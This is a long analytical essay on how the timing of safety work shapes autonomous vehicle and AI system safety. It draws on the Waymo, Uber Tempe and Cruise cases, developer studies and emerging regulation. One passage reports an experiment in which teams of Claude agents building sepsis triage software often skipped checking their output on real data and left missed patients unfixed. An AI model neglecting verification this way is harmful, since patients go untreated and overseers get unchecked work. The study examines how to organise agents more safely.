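Waymo's move onto freeways was a change of task and followed a similar course. The company began carrying passengers on Californian freeways in November 2025, paused in May 2026 after cars entered construction zones, and returned in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides after California DMV says the robotaxis* (2026). On 5 November three of its cars drove into a closed section near Burlingame, and six days later California barred its driverless cars from freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* quotes the state's complaint that the incident happened after Waymo had taken corrective action. Waymo filed another recall over closed freeway lanes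 on 19 November and was still working on the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

Together, the Waymo cases support premise 4, with the qualification that the evidence does not all expire at once. The August release invalidated the evidence about school buses, but there is no sign that it invalidated other evidence, such as that on how the cars detect pedestrians. Engineers often cannot tell which evidence has expired until something happens on the road.

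### Whether frequent updates make systems safer

Releasing fewer updates would keep safety evidence valid for longer. Many developers would object that frequent updates keep their systems safe by correcting faults in weeks that a carmaker of the past would have left on the road for years. Waymo's record gives this some support. An analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, although its accidents in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew. Waymo claims 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026).

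These figures do not separate the effect of the updates from the effect of new routes and cities. An overall crash rate can also fall while one behaviour gets worse. The school bus violations that Waymo traced to the August release caused no collisions, so they would not have appeared in the crash rate. If a developer replaces its software every five weeks, the test for a doubled crash rate finishes just as the developer withdraws the version being tested.

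The objection is strongest against a rule that every update needs a complete new safety case. Suppose an update would halve the rate of serious events, from one per million miles to one per two million, in the fleet that drives two million miles a week. Each week of delay then results in one additional serious event, so an eight-week reassessment results in eight. Suppose also that the update might contain a new fault that adds one event per million miles, and that monitoring would reveal it after five weeks. The fault would cause ten events in that time. An eight-week reassessment is worthwhile only if it has more than an 80% chance of preventing such a fault. One week of tests aimed at the behaviours most likely to have changed is worthwhile if the chance is above 10%.

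The result depends on how quickly somebody notices the fault. If nobody is counting the events and the fault stays on the road for fifty weeks, it causes a hundred of them, and the eight-week reassessment is worthwhile even if the chance that the update has a fault is only 8%. A developer that wants to release quickly therefore needs good monitoring first, and longer tests for any update that could affect a harm too rare to count.

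## How development practice decides when hazards are dealt with

Good monitoring and longer tests require staff and time, which safety engineers seldom control. Premise 5 is that developers' practice largely determines when safety engineers join a project. If this is true, delays should come from how companies ordinarily build software, and a company should be able to start safety work earlier without waiting for a new law.

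*AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2025) looked at what developers do at each stage of a project. The researchers interviewed 16 people who build software on models trained by others, surveyed 86 practitioners and classified 874 reported AI incidents. Fourteen of the interviewees described testing for failures, and eleven described improving the model in repeated rounds. Only five described studying a model before adopting it, and only three described examining its data.

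In the survey, 97% of respondents rated the content of the data they use to adapt a model as very or extremely important, so the gap is not explained by developers who did not know that this data matters. Because only about one in ten of the systems these developers worked on was safety-critical, the study shows what habits machine-learning developers might bring to a carmaker, but not how carmakers work.

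### Prototypes and milestones

Developers build a prototype to show that something can work, so they rarely write safety requirements for it. Suppose two developers build a landslip detector in a month from 500 summer photographs, and it impresses the railway's managers. The quickest way to turn it into a product is to add more photographs from the same camera and sort them into the same three classes. By the time a safety engineer first sees the detector, the camera and classes chosen for the demonstration are already fixed.

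There is little direct evidence for this mechanism. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) comes closest. It studied 14 developers writing software with AI coding assistants, and twelve did not mention security in their first instructions. One developer said the result was good enough for the study but that he would not accept it at work. Another said that people were putting AI-written code into production while executives pushed the tools without understanding their weaknesses. The study was about security rather than safety, and it did not follow any code into a product, so it cannot show how often careless first versions end up in use.

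There is better evidence that milestones delay safety work. Developers have a date for demonstrating a new feature, often to a customer, but nothing to demonstrate when they remove a hazard. For *The Perils of Agency* (2026), Lee, He and colleagues interviewed 35 IBM developers for about an hour each. All of them worked on AI agents, programs that use a language model to plan and carry out tasks with other software. Each developer ranked five risks to their product and drew a diagram of the controls for one risk they had tried to reduce.

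Twenty-two of the 35 developers said controls added engineering work, and twelve said the controls made the agent perform worse. Ten said reducing risks competed with business priorities, and nine had delayed this work because of time pressure. The developers did act on risks that threatened the agent's performance, its adoption by users or its compliance with the law. They paid less attention to harms further from the product, such as lost jobs. Pedestrians are in a similar position, because they neither buy nor use the car that might hit them.

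IBM had an AI ethics board and software for managing AI risks at the time, and Lee and colleagues recruited only developers who had already worked on such risks. Developers elsewhere may well postpone more controls. But most of these agents did office work such as customer support, where postponing a control is less likely to lead to injury.

### The standing of data work

Training data largely specifies what a learned component does, yet the people who collect and label it often have little influence. In 2021 Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues at Google published interviews with 53 AI practitioners in India, the United States and several African countries, working in fields such as health and conservation. Ninety-two per cent had experienced at least one "data cascade", in which an early problem with data causes a series of later problems. The paper's title quotes a practitioner's complaint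 that everyone wants to do the model work and not the data work.

Cascades delay safety work because people rarely see the damage when it happens. If two labellers disagree in the third week about whether wet clay counts as a landslip, the only immediate sign is a few inconsistent labels. Months later, the detector misses wet clay, and by then the labellers may have left. A labeller who notices the problem earlier probably lacks the authority to postpone training.

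Some of this persists in safety-conscious companies. For *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception*, Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten engineers at one carmaker about data leakage, where a model's test data contain its training images or near-copies of them. The engineers usually noticed leakage when results looked odd, and seldom used a dedicated tool to find it. To prevent it, they relied mostly on experience and on colleagues sharing what they knew. The paper also cites earlier findings that teams often treat data as temporary rather than as a component to engineer. None of this measures how much credit data work receives today, so the evidence for its low standing still comes mainly from 2021.

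### Different methods and vocabularies

Safety engineers use "validation" to mean checking that the team has built the right system, whereas a machine-learning developer's validation set is data for comparing versions of a model during development. If the developer reports that validation is complete, the safety engineer may believe someone has checked the detector against what a foot patrol would find.

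*Exploring CoCo Challenges in ML Engineering Teams* (2026), a study of the semiconductor industry, reviews earlier research on such misunderstandings. A 2022 project drew on 45 interviews in 28 organisations and found problems with communication, documentation, engineering and process. A later project found that software engineers and data scientists lacked a shared vocabulary. The software engineers thought mainly about architecture and deployment, and the data scientists about experiments and models. Safety engineers think differently from both groups.

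The carmaker's engineers also differed in how they understood data leakage. Those who built models saw it as a mistake in dividing the data, while those who designed or verified the whole system asked whether the data were representative and covered enough driving situations. For example, a model builder could truthfully say that no image appeared in both the training and the test set, and a verification engineer could take this to mean that the test covered fog. Only two of the ten engineers worked in design and only two in verification, so the pattern is only plausible, and it comes from one company.

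Few machine-learning teams have anyone who can carry out a hazard analysis. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong (2025) argues that practitioners seldom use methods such as STPA because these need experienced experts and a lot of labour. Hong proposes that a language model do part of an STPA, with people checking the critical steps, but does not measure how well this works.

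*The Competence Shadow* (2026) warns that managers who see such tools draft an analysis in minutes may stop giving engineers time to think about unusual cases. Vendors already promise to cut certification effort by 60 to 80%. This paper is also theoretical, but both arguments could be right. A draft in the first week would help a team that otherwise would have started in the second year, but it would harm a team whose engineers used to spend a month on the same analysis.

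*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends that AI companies with no structured method assign one or two people to try STPA on a single threat. Someone who already works in system safety could learn STPA within a few weeks. A shortage of experts is therefore a weak reason for a large company not to try it, though the estimate excludes the time needed to learn system safety itself.

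### Short release cycles

Many software teams use agile development, in which they work in cycles of a few weeks, choose tasks from an ordered list called a backlog, and finish each cycle with working software. A hazard that arises from the interaction of several parts is hard to write as a single task, and a thorough hazard analysis can take longer than a cycle.

Suppose a team releases new driving software every two weeks, and its testers need three weeks to verify each one. After a year the team has produced 26 releases and the testers have finished 17. They are now checking software that the team replaced four months ago. In practice the testers would skip releases or shorten the tests, and either choice leaves some versions on the road with less evidence than the safety case assumes.

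Saeeda and Abraham (2026), in *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, found similar backlogs in the car industry. Between March and June 2025 they interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers who worked on systems that detect and track objects around a car. Written requirements fell behind what the models did, and tests fell behind the requirements. A new camera or LiDAR changes the range and resolution that the rest of the system relies on, so skipping recalibration can lead to conflicting sensor readings. They also report that risk analysis lags behind new designs. Some of these conclusions rest on brief remarks, such as one engineer's comment that new tools give different risk scores, and the interviews do not show how long the delays last.

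Agile methods can include safety work if a team plans for it. SafeScrum, which researchers in Norway developed for safety-critical software, keeps safety requirements and ordinary features in separate backlogs. This makes postponed safety tasks visible, but someone still has to insist that the team complete them before a release.

### Authority to stop a release

Fifteen of the 35 IBM developers described limited ownership of risks that came from other teams' components or seemed outside their own job. One team had to work around a security weakness in a tool it depended on because the tool's owners did not consider the weakness a priority. Another developer said that too few senior people had experience with AI agents and that nobody was ready to take responsibility.

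Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. *Safety engineering, role responsibility and lessons from the Uber ATG Tempe Accident* (Ryan Conmy, Porter and Habli, 2023) illustrates it with a database of more than 100,000 road-sign images, some of them mislabelled. The people who compiled it never expected anyone to use it in a car. The engineers who train a car's sign detector on it cannot check every image by hand. If the car misses a stop sign, both groups contributed to the failure, but neither had the job of preventing it.

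Researchers cannot easily test whether giving one person that job would help, because companies will not assign authority at random, but they can test this with teams of AI agents. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same programming tasks to a single agent and to a team of one project manager and eight programmers. Each team ran on one of five Claude models from Anthropic.

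In one task, the agents had to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average, but the agents could not meet both. Twenty-eight of the 100 test patients had sepsis, so the software had to treat at least 27 patients at $4,000 each, and discharging the other 73 cost $500 each. That comes to an average of $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose how many cases to miss to save money.

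Teams usually missed more cases than single agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams. It was 35 or 36 points lower with two other models, and the difference was no more than about 5 points with the remaining two. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, or to fix the problem once they had noticed. When Srinivasan and colleagues controlled for these three behaviours, the average advantage of a single agent fell from 24 points to 4.

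They then tried different ways of organising the team. Naming one programmer safety lead, with permission to change anyone's code, raised the share of cases caught by an average of 26 points. Adding a safety document that the manager wrote before dividing up the work raised the gain to 32 points, and this combination was the most reliable. A group chat helped only some models. Having programmers review each other's code did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems, and neither did telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety.

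In a second task, in which the agents built a news recommender, the gaps were smaller. The same combination again worked best, although it only partly closed the gap for one model. Diffusion of responsibility explained less of the difference in this task. The agents were all Claude models, which may respond to a job title differently from people, who have careers to protect and managers to please. The experiment varied who was responsible for safety but not how early that agent joined. Still, it suggests that a company should be wary of relying on peer review and shared responsibility when it could make one person responsible for safety and let that person change the product.

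### The Tempe crash

The death in Tempe in 2018 shows several of these mechanisms in one company. On the evening of 18 March, a woman was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any pedestrian crossing, as a Volvo controlled by driving software from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group approached at 44 mph. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the collision.

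The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, from about 107 m away. Over the next four seconds the software reclassified her several times, as a vehicle, an unknown object or a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Each change erased the record of her earlier positions, so the software kept treating her as a new object that was either standing still or travelling along the next lane.

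The software was also poorly prepared for people crossing the road away from a crossing. It normally predicted movement partly from an object's likely goal, such as following a lane, but crossing there was not one of the goals it could assign. It could still have predicted the woman's path from her movement if it had consistently recognised her as a pedestrian.

The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed its response by one second. Uber had added this delay to prevent false alarms from causing violent braking and to let the human operator take over, but the car did not alert the operator when the delay began. The software also limited how hard the car could brake. If braking to that limit could not prevent a collision, the software slowed the car gently instead of braking hard to make the impact less severe. The car hit the woman at 39 mph, and she died.

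By a rough estimate from the NTSB's data, removing the delay alone would probably not have prevented the collision. When the emergency began, the car was about 22 m from her and travelling at 43 mph. Its settings let the deceleration increase by only 5 m/s² each second. Even if it had started braking immediately, it would have hit her at more than 30 mph. With the limit Uber later adopted, 20 m/s² each second, it would have hit her at 20 to 25 mph.

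The Volvo had its own automatic braking system, which Uber switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two companies feared that their radars would interfere with each other, and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Volvo's system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three.

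That left the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events. It then gave both jobs to one person with a tablet, which allowed it to run more cars. Supervisors rarely checked the video from inside the cars, although they had caught 18 operators breaking the phone rules in the previous year.

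Uber's self-driving group had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department, no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. Those duties fell to the head of operations, who had no experience in safety management. The test cars had carried members of the public for free until November 2017. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. It also cited the woman's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and weak state oversight.

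Uber stopped testing the next day and resumed nine months later on a one-mile loop, at no more than 25 mph. By then it had made these changes:

- The software kept an object's history when its class changed, and could predict that a pedestrian would cross anywhere.
- It no longer waited before emergency braking, and it braked hard even when it could only reduce the force of a collision.
- Volvo's braking system stayed on, after Uber changed the frequency of its own radars and the two companies agreed which system had priority.
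- Each car had two operators again, and a camera alerted the driver and a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds.
- A separate safety department had an experienced head, and any employee could ask for testing to stop.

### Which failings earlier safety work would have prevented

The failings at Uber fall into all four kinds of lateness:

| Failing | Kind of lateness | Reason |
|---|---|---|
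| No safety plan or safety department | Late start | Uber created the department after its cars had spent at least 18 months on public roads |
| No goal of crossing away from crossings | Late action | Uber already trained its operators to expect such pedestrians |
| Lost history when an object's class changed | Late discovery | Replaying recorded drives would probably have revealed it |
| Delay and limits on emergency braking | Late action | Uber knew of both and relied on the operator to make up for them |
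| Volvo's braking switched off | Late action | The conflict had a solution, which the companies found after the crash |
| Poor checks on phone use | Late action | Uber had already caught 18 operators |
| One operator instead of two | Lapsed assurance | Any confidence that came from having two people in the car no longer applied |

The last classification is loose, because Uber had no safety case that could lapse.

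The software's poor handling of pedestrians away from crossings is the failure that earlier safety work would most clearly have prevented. People in cities often cross the road away from crossings, so anyone could have listed this hazard before Uber built a car. Uber's operator trainers knew about it too, but their knowledge had not been turned into a software requirement, which is a normal part of hazard analysis. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, its September 2018 software recognised the woman as a pedestrian from 88 m away and braked in time. Several things had changed in that software, so the simulation does not show which change was responsible.

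The other failings are weaker evidence for early engagement. A safety engineer could have asked for compatible radars before Uber bought any, but Uber fixed the conflict afterwards, so the early choice had not ruled out the better control. In autumn 2017, long after the concept stage, Uber decided to use one operator. Challenging that decision would have required safety work that continued through testing.

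Appicharla (2026), in *Accident Case Study Analysis of Developmental Automated Driving System Collison*, warns that people who know the outcome of an accident exaggerate what others could have foreseen, and judge decisions by how they turned out. They can therefore overrate what earlier analysis would have found. One safeguard is to count only hazards that the company demonstrably knew about beforehand. This includes pedestrians outside crossings and operators on their phones, but excludes the lost tracking history.

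The method of analysis also matters. Ryan Conmy and colleagues compared the crash with a bow-tie analysis, a common diagram of a hazard's causes and consequences, and found that the analysis would have left out several of the roles and causes that the NTSB identified. An early analysis of that kind could have covered pedestrians but missed the supervision of the operators.

Uber's recovery is good evidence for premise 5. The United States had no federal safety standard for self-driving systems before the crash or when testing resumed, yet in nine months the company created a safety department and brought in experienced people to run it. It could have done so in 2016, but it acted only after a death, a federal investigation and an order from Arizona's governor to stop testing, so outside pressure helped.

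### Cruise's collision in October 2023

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was much better organised for safety. It had a safety department and a formal safety management system, and Fortune (2019) reported that it used two people in each test car when Uber had cut back to one. By 2023 its robotaxis were carrying passengers in San Francisco with no operator on board.

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 6 m. The engineering firm Exponent, which investigated for Cruise, found that the software had mistaken the collision for an impact from the side. Pulling over would have been reasonable after a minor side impact.

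Cruise probably discovered this danger late, unless the company had foreseen it and judged it too rare to deal with. An analyst using STPA would ask when pulling over could be dangerous, and one answer is when a person is trapped under the car. A human driver who had just hit someone would normally get out and look.

Cruise staff learned of the dragging within a day, but the company kept its driverless cars on the road until California suspended its permits on 24 October. Cruise then recalled 950 cars to change how they behaved after a collision.

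The comparison with Uber shows that a safety department does not guarantee that anyone will think of a particular hazard, or that the company will stop its cars when it learns of one. Cruise's safety department may still have prevented collisions, which nobody can count. The comparison is limited because the two programmes differed in size and in the years they operated, and only Cruise had removed its operators.

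### Fast iteration as a way of finding hazards

Many developers would say that short cycles don't delay safety work, because a team that builds, tests and corrects its software every two weeks meets real hazards sooner than one that spends six months analysing a design on paper. Analysts miss hazards, and software is often easy to fix. Uber had corrected the main software faults in its simulation within six months of the crash.

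The argument works well for common hazards. If a car brakes for plastic bags once in every hundred trips, a week of driving will reveal it, while a hazard analysis may never include it. Rare hazards can go unseen even after many trips. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. If the situation that killed the pedestrian arose once in 50,000 trips on average, there was a 37% chance that the cars had never met it before. An analyst can list "pedestrian crosses at night away from a crossing" as a hazard on the first day of development.

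Testing can also lead developers to make the wrong changes, because frequent minor crashes can easily outweigh a rare fatal one when they decide what to fix next. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber recorded 37 earlier crashes and incidents with its software in control. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. A team that learned mainly from this record would want its cars to brake less abruptly, and Uber's delay before emergency braking had that effect. The NTSB does not connect the delay to these crashes, and Uber's stated reason for it was false alarms.

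Encountering a hazard also does not ensure that anyone deals with it. Uber's operators told investigators that they regularly encountered people crossing the road outside pedestrian crossings while the software was driving. The operators had a tablet for reporting unusual behaviour by the car, and engineers regularly reviewed video from the road-facing cameras. But the company had no safety manager whose job was to look through those reports for hazards.

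Teams can iterate quickly without exposing the public to every new version by testing in simulation and on closed tracks first. They can also make hazard analysis part of each cycle by asking which assumptions a change affects and which new situations came up in the last two weeks of driving. For a small change, this analysis might take an hour. Developers who work this way can deal with common hazards through fast iteration and still have a chance of catching rare ones before a car meets them on the road.

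## What regulation can do about timing

A company can add an hour of hazard analysis to every development cycle without any law requiring it, and can drop it just as easily. According to Premise 5, when safety engineers join depends *largely* on developers' practice, which implies that regulation has less influence. Whether that is true of a particular rule depends partly on when the rule first applies. Under the British railway rules described earlier, for example, a robot can spend two years on closed lines before the assessment process covers it. Some rules require approval before a product goes on sale, some govern how developers work before that, and some apply for as long as the product is in use, though a single law often does all three.

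### Approval before sale

In the European Union, an authority must test and approve a vehicle type before its manufacturer can sell it. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Sidley. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs European approval of fully automated vehicles, and the version now in force dates from 24 March 2026. The European Union sets criteria for judging whether the manufacturer's safety concept covers the relevant traffic scenarios, hazards and risks. Authorities also judge the manufacturer's test results, especially those from simulation.

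The need for approval strengthens the position of safety engineers, because managers who ignore them risk a refusal. But the refusal would come after the company had chosen its cameras and trained its models, so its effect on early decisions depends on how likely managers think it is. Suppose hazard analysis at the concept stage would delay a car by two months. Without the analysis, the authority might refuse approval, which would force a twelve-month redesign. If managers expect a refusal in one case in ten, skipping the analysis causes an average delay of only 1.2 months, so a company that cared only about its launch date would skip it. The analysis saves time on average only if the chance of refusal is above one in six.

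An approval rule leads developers to start safety work earlier only if they expect the authority to find weaknesses and act on them. The authority may be reluctant to refuse a car that has taken years to develop, and may instead approve it with a condition, such as a ban on driving in heavy rain. Teams that start safety work late are often left with this kind of control.

### An audited development process

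The European regulation also requires manufacturers to have a safety management system, a set of processes for finding and controlling hazards. New United Nations rules for automated driving systems take this approach further. A UN forum on vehicle standards approved them in June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls them the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving.

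The forum adopted the rules under two treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement whose members recognise one another's vehicle approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified members of the draft on 30 July 2026. The regulation takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of them object, so in December 2026 it is not yet in force. That many objections seem unlikely, since The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that more than half of the 62 members voted in June, all in favour.

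The parallel text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, belongs to a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, China and Canada. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country decides through its own procedures whether to adopt the regulation. Sidley's lawyers think the United States almost certainly won't. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises UN working papers, NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance and is taking comments until 31 July 2027. In *UN automated driving regulation*, Gardner (2026) expects the British government to follow the UN rules as it fills in the details of its Automated Vehicles Act 2024.

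Under the UN rules, a manufacturer's safety management system must cover development, production and operation, and internal and external auditors check it periodically. The manufacturer must also present a safety case showing that the car poses no unreasonable risk. The car must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, but the rules set no numerical limits. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative told the forum that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and reports from operation than on pass-or-fail tests.

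An authority can learn things from auditing the process that it cannot learn from the finished product. If a similar rule covered the track robot, an auditor could ask for the list of hazards as it stood before the developers collected their images. If the first entry was dated a month after the detector was trained, the auditor would know that safety work had started late, however well the detector performed. But manufacturers design their own management systems, so one could schedule its hazard analysis after signing the camera contract and still follow its own process.

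Training data may need rules of their own. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed a separate management system for AI in vehicles, which would cover how manufacturers handle data and how they develop, test and change models. Auditors could then check how training images were chosen and labelled. The proposal is also meant to avoid re-approval whenever a manufacturer updates a model, so manufacturers would have to use their own change control to detect updates that invalidate earlier evidence.

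### Duties after release

The UN rules require manufacturers to monitor their cars in use, investigate safety-relevant events, report them to the authorities and revise their hazard analysis accordingly. Cars also have to record safety data in a standard format. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) notes that a standing order from NHTSA already requires American companies to report certain crashes. That duty is narrower than the UN one, and a rule limited to crashes would have missed Waymo's early school bus violations.

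Reporting duties mainly address late action. A company that must report a hazard to the authorities within a set time can't secretly leave it unaddressed for a year. These duties help less when a failure stops hundreds of cars at once, as happened during San Francisco's power cuts. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed adding an emergency recovery plan for failures across a fleet, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

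*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* also states that the EU's AI Act treats many parts of automated driving as high-risk, with duties that include risk management, logging and monitoring after sale. However, the Act leaves cars largely to vehicle-approval law, so these duties would apply to carmakers mainly through later changes to that law.

The US Food and Drug Administration can review planned updates to a medical device before the maker carries them out. Since December 2022, US law has let the maker submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its application. The plan sets out the changes the maker expects to make, how it will test each one and what risks each could bring. If the agency authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again.

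The maker of the lung-scan model discussed earlier could include retraining for new scanners in such a plan, and state what share of nodules the retrained model must find. To write this, the maker has to work out before release which evidence a new scanner would invalidate. It has a commercial reason to do so, because good planning can avoid a later application. Significant changes outside the plan, including any that nobody foresaw, still need a new application.

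### Staged oversight in Utah

A regulator can also let a system operate under close supervision and relax the supervision in steps. Utah is trying this with an app that prescribes acne treatments. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can adjust a rule for one product for a limited time, but only with the agency that regulates the field. For this pilot, Utah suspended its requirement that a licensed clinician write each prescription.

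The start-up Nolla Health began the one-year pilot on 5 October 2026. Patients scan their faces and answer questions about their health, and the software chooses from eight creams and gels. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes the stages:

1. For the first 100 patients, a physician reviews each prescription before it goes out.
2. For the next 400, the software issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them afterwards.
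3. From then on, a physician checks at least 10% of prescriptions once a month.

Accounts of the last stage differ, and KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions* describes a weekly sample. Throughout the pilot, Nolla must report harmful reactions within 24 hours and tell the state how often its software agrees with the physicians, according to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*.

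NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* reports that Nolla's software agreed with doctors in more than 96% of cases in internal tests. If agreement in the pilot is exactly 96%, physicians will disagree with about four of the first 100 prescriptions and can stop each of those. They will disagree with about 16 of the next 400, but only after patients have received them. Of the following 1,000, they would disagree with about 40, but a 10% sample will include only about four of those. Many of these disagreements will be harmless, since two dermatologists can reasonably choose different creams.

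Rare mistakes are harder to catch. Suppose the software gives one patient in 300 a treatment that could do real harm, perhaps because it fails to exclude someone who is pregnant. The chance that no such case occurs is 72% among the first 100 patients and 19% among the first 500. The state could then relax its supervision before anyone had seen the problem. After that, a 10% sample would miss nine cases in ten, and the state would depend on patients to report harm.

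Nolla's supervision changes with the number of patients. Utah set a stricter condition for two other pilots, one for refilling medicines and one for pelvic floor therapy. HealthDay reports that those companies need regulators' written approval before they reduce human oversight, so officials can look at the results first.

The stages limit harm from software that already exists, so they cannot influence how Nolla chose its training images. Utah's handling of its medical licensing board is more informative about early involvement. In an earlier pilot, the state let a company called Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions, with clinicians reviewing the first 250 renewals in each drug class (JD Supra, *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*). The board protested that nobody had consulted it. Eleven of its 14 members signed a letter of objection on 20 April 2026,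 and the state replied the next day (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). Utah kept the programme but removed two drugs from it.

Nolla met the board before the state approved its pilot, and a physician chosen by the board now oversees the prescription reviews. The board therefore helped decide how supervision would work in the second pilot, whereas in the first it could only ask for changes to a programme already running. This fits the argument for early involvement, but two pilots are weak evidence. The board's protest may have given it more influence the second time, and acne creams carry less risk than many long-term medications.

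### Regulators who join projects early

Some regulators get involved much earlier than Utah's licensing board did. Thieme and colleagues report that Britain's rail regulator takes part early to understand what an autonomous system is for and what it will need. The Norwegian Maritime Authority has joined several projects on autonomous cargo and passenger vessels to find out where existing rules cause difficulty and how to resolve it. If the law requires someone on board a ferry, a company planning one without a bridge or crew space needs to know before it designs the hull.

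Early contact also lets developers learn what evidence will persuade the regulator while they can still collect it, and the regulator learns too. *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), a report for Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, found that the regulator's safety principles were strong but that its guidance needed interpretation for machine learning. It advised ONR to take an active part in research and standards and to help build expertise in the industry.

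Thieme and colleagues note that regulators in other countries and industries stay out of projects to remain impartial and avoid favouring particular solutions. A regulator that gives advice has the same conflict of interest as a safety engineer who does, and it must also be fair to competing companies. If the maritime authority spends two years with one company's collision-avoidance system, it may come to see that design as normal and demand more evidence from a rival with a different design.

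Using separate teams for advice and decisions can reduce the first problem, and publishing the advice can reduce the second. Regulators can also limit themselves to questions of evidence, as an independent assessor does. Formal disclaimers are weaker protection. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Utah's First-in-the-Nation Regulatory Innovation* states that an agreement with a company is not an endorsement of its technology. Yet the office has legal goals of both protecting the public and fostering innovation, so its staff have some reason to want a pilot to succeed. Requiring a second agency's consent is a better safeguard, if that agency is willing to refuse.

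Regulators that avoid early involvement can still lose some independence. Thieme and colleagues warn that staying away can leave them with gaps in their knowledge of the technology. An official who first sees a learned collision-avoidance system when the developer applies for approval will depend heavily on the developer's explanation. Early involvement limited to questions of evidence therefore seems better where a regulator has enough staff to separate its advisers from its decision-makers. No study has yet compared the safety of ships or trains approved with and without such involvement.

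### Regulatory lag

Rules often arrive after the technology they cover. In *A Functional Safety Approach to Support Maritime Autonomy*, Barker, Groom and Hussain (2025) write that assurance for autonomous ships has not kept up with the technology. Traditional approaches assume that a system always behaves the same way, or rely on a crew to reduce the risk. In June 2025 the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, was still developing its code for autonomous ships, and Barker and colleagues expected a mandatory version by 2032. Until there is a common standard, developers and authorities must work out most approvals case by case.

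Thieme and colleagues point out that the organisation only makes recommendations to its member states, so even after an international text is finished, a country that has not adopted it can turn away a ship built to follow it.

Regulation does not have to lag behind technology. The Star's *UN: Autonomous car rules advancing faster than the vehicles themselves* (2024) reports that François Guichard, secretary of the UN working party on automated vehicles, said rules for electric cars had been ready before the cars reached the market, and rules for hydrogen vehicles were also in place. But driverless taxis got ahead of the UN rules, which were still in draft at the end of 2025. By then there were about 8,000 of the taxis in the United States and China, according to International Energy Agency figures in The Korea Herald.

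The technology also changes while officials write the rules. The UN rules took roughly ten years to finalise, according to Sidley. In October 2026, less than four months after they were adopted, Japan asked how the rules should deal with end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from interpreting camera images to choosing how to drive. Japan is concerned that investigators may be unable to reproduce such a model's decisions or find the cause of an accident. It proposed identifying the issues first and amending the rules later.

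A British paper for the same meeting found that some requirements in the UN rules have no matching assessment instructions, and some instructions have no matching requirement. Officials are still drafting guidance on how to interpret the rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

Rules about process go out of date more slowly than rules about technology. A duty to analyse hazards throughout development applies to an end-to-end model as much as to any other, even if nobody has agreed what the analysis should contain. But a general duty is also easier to meet with paperwork alone.

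### What auditors see

Many decisions that matter for safety are small and leave little trace. For example, a developer discards some blurred images, or a manager puts off relabelling until after a demonstration. An auditor who visits once a year mostly sees documents. A team that releases software every two weeks will make 26 releases between visits. If the team skipped an important test on one of them, an auditor who examines three releases at random has a 12% chance of choosing that one.

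Documents can also describe a practice that hardly exists. Before the Tempe crash, Uber had a rule against operators using their phones, but an auditor who read it would not have learned how rarely supervisors checked the video.

Safety cases have a similar weakness. A team can train its detector first and then hire someone to write a safety case in the last two months. If the tests are good, every claim in the safety case may be true, and an authority that reads only the final version has little way of telling that it was written so late.

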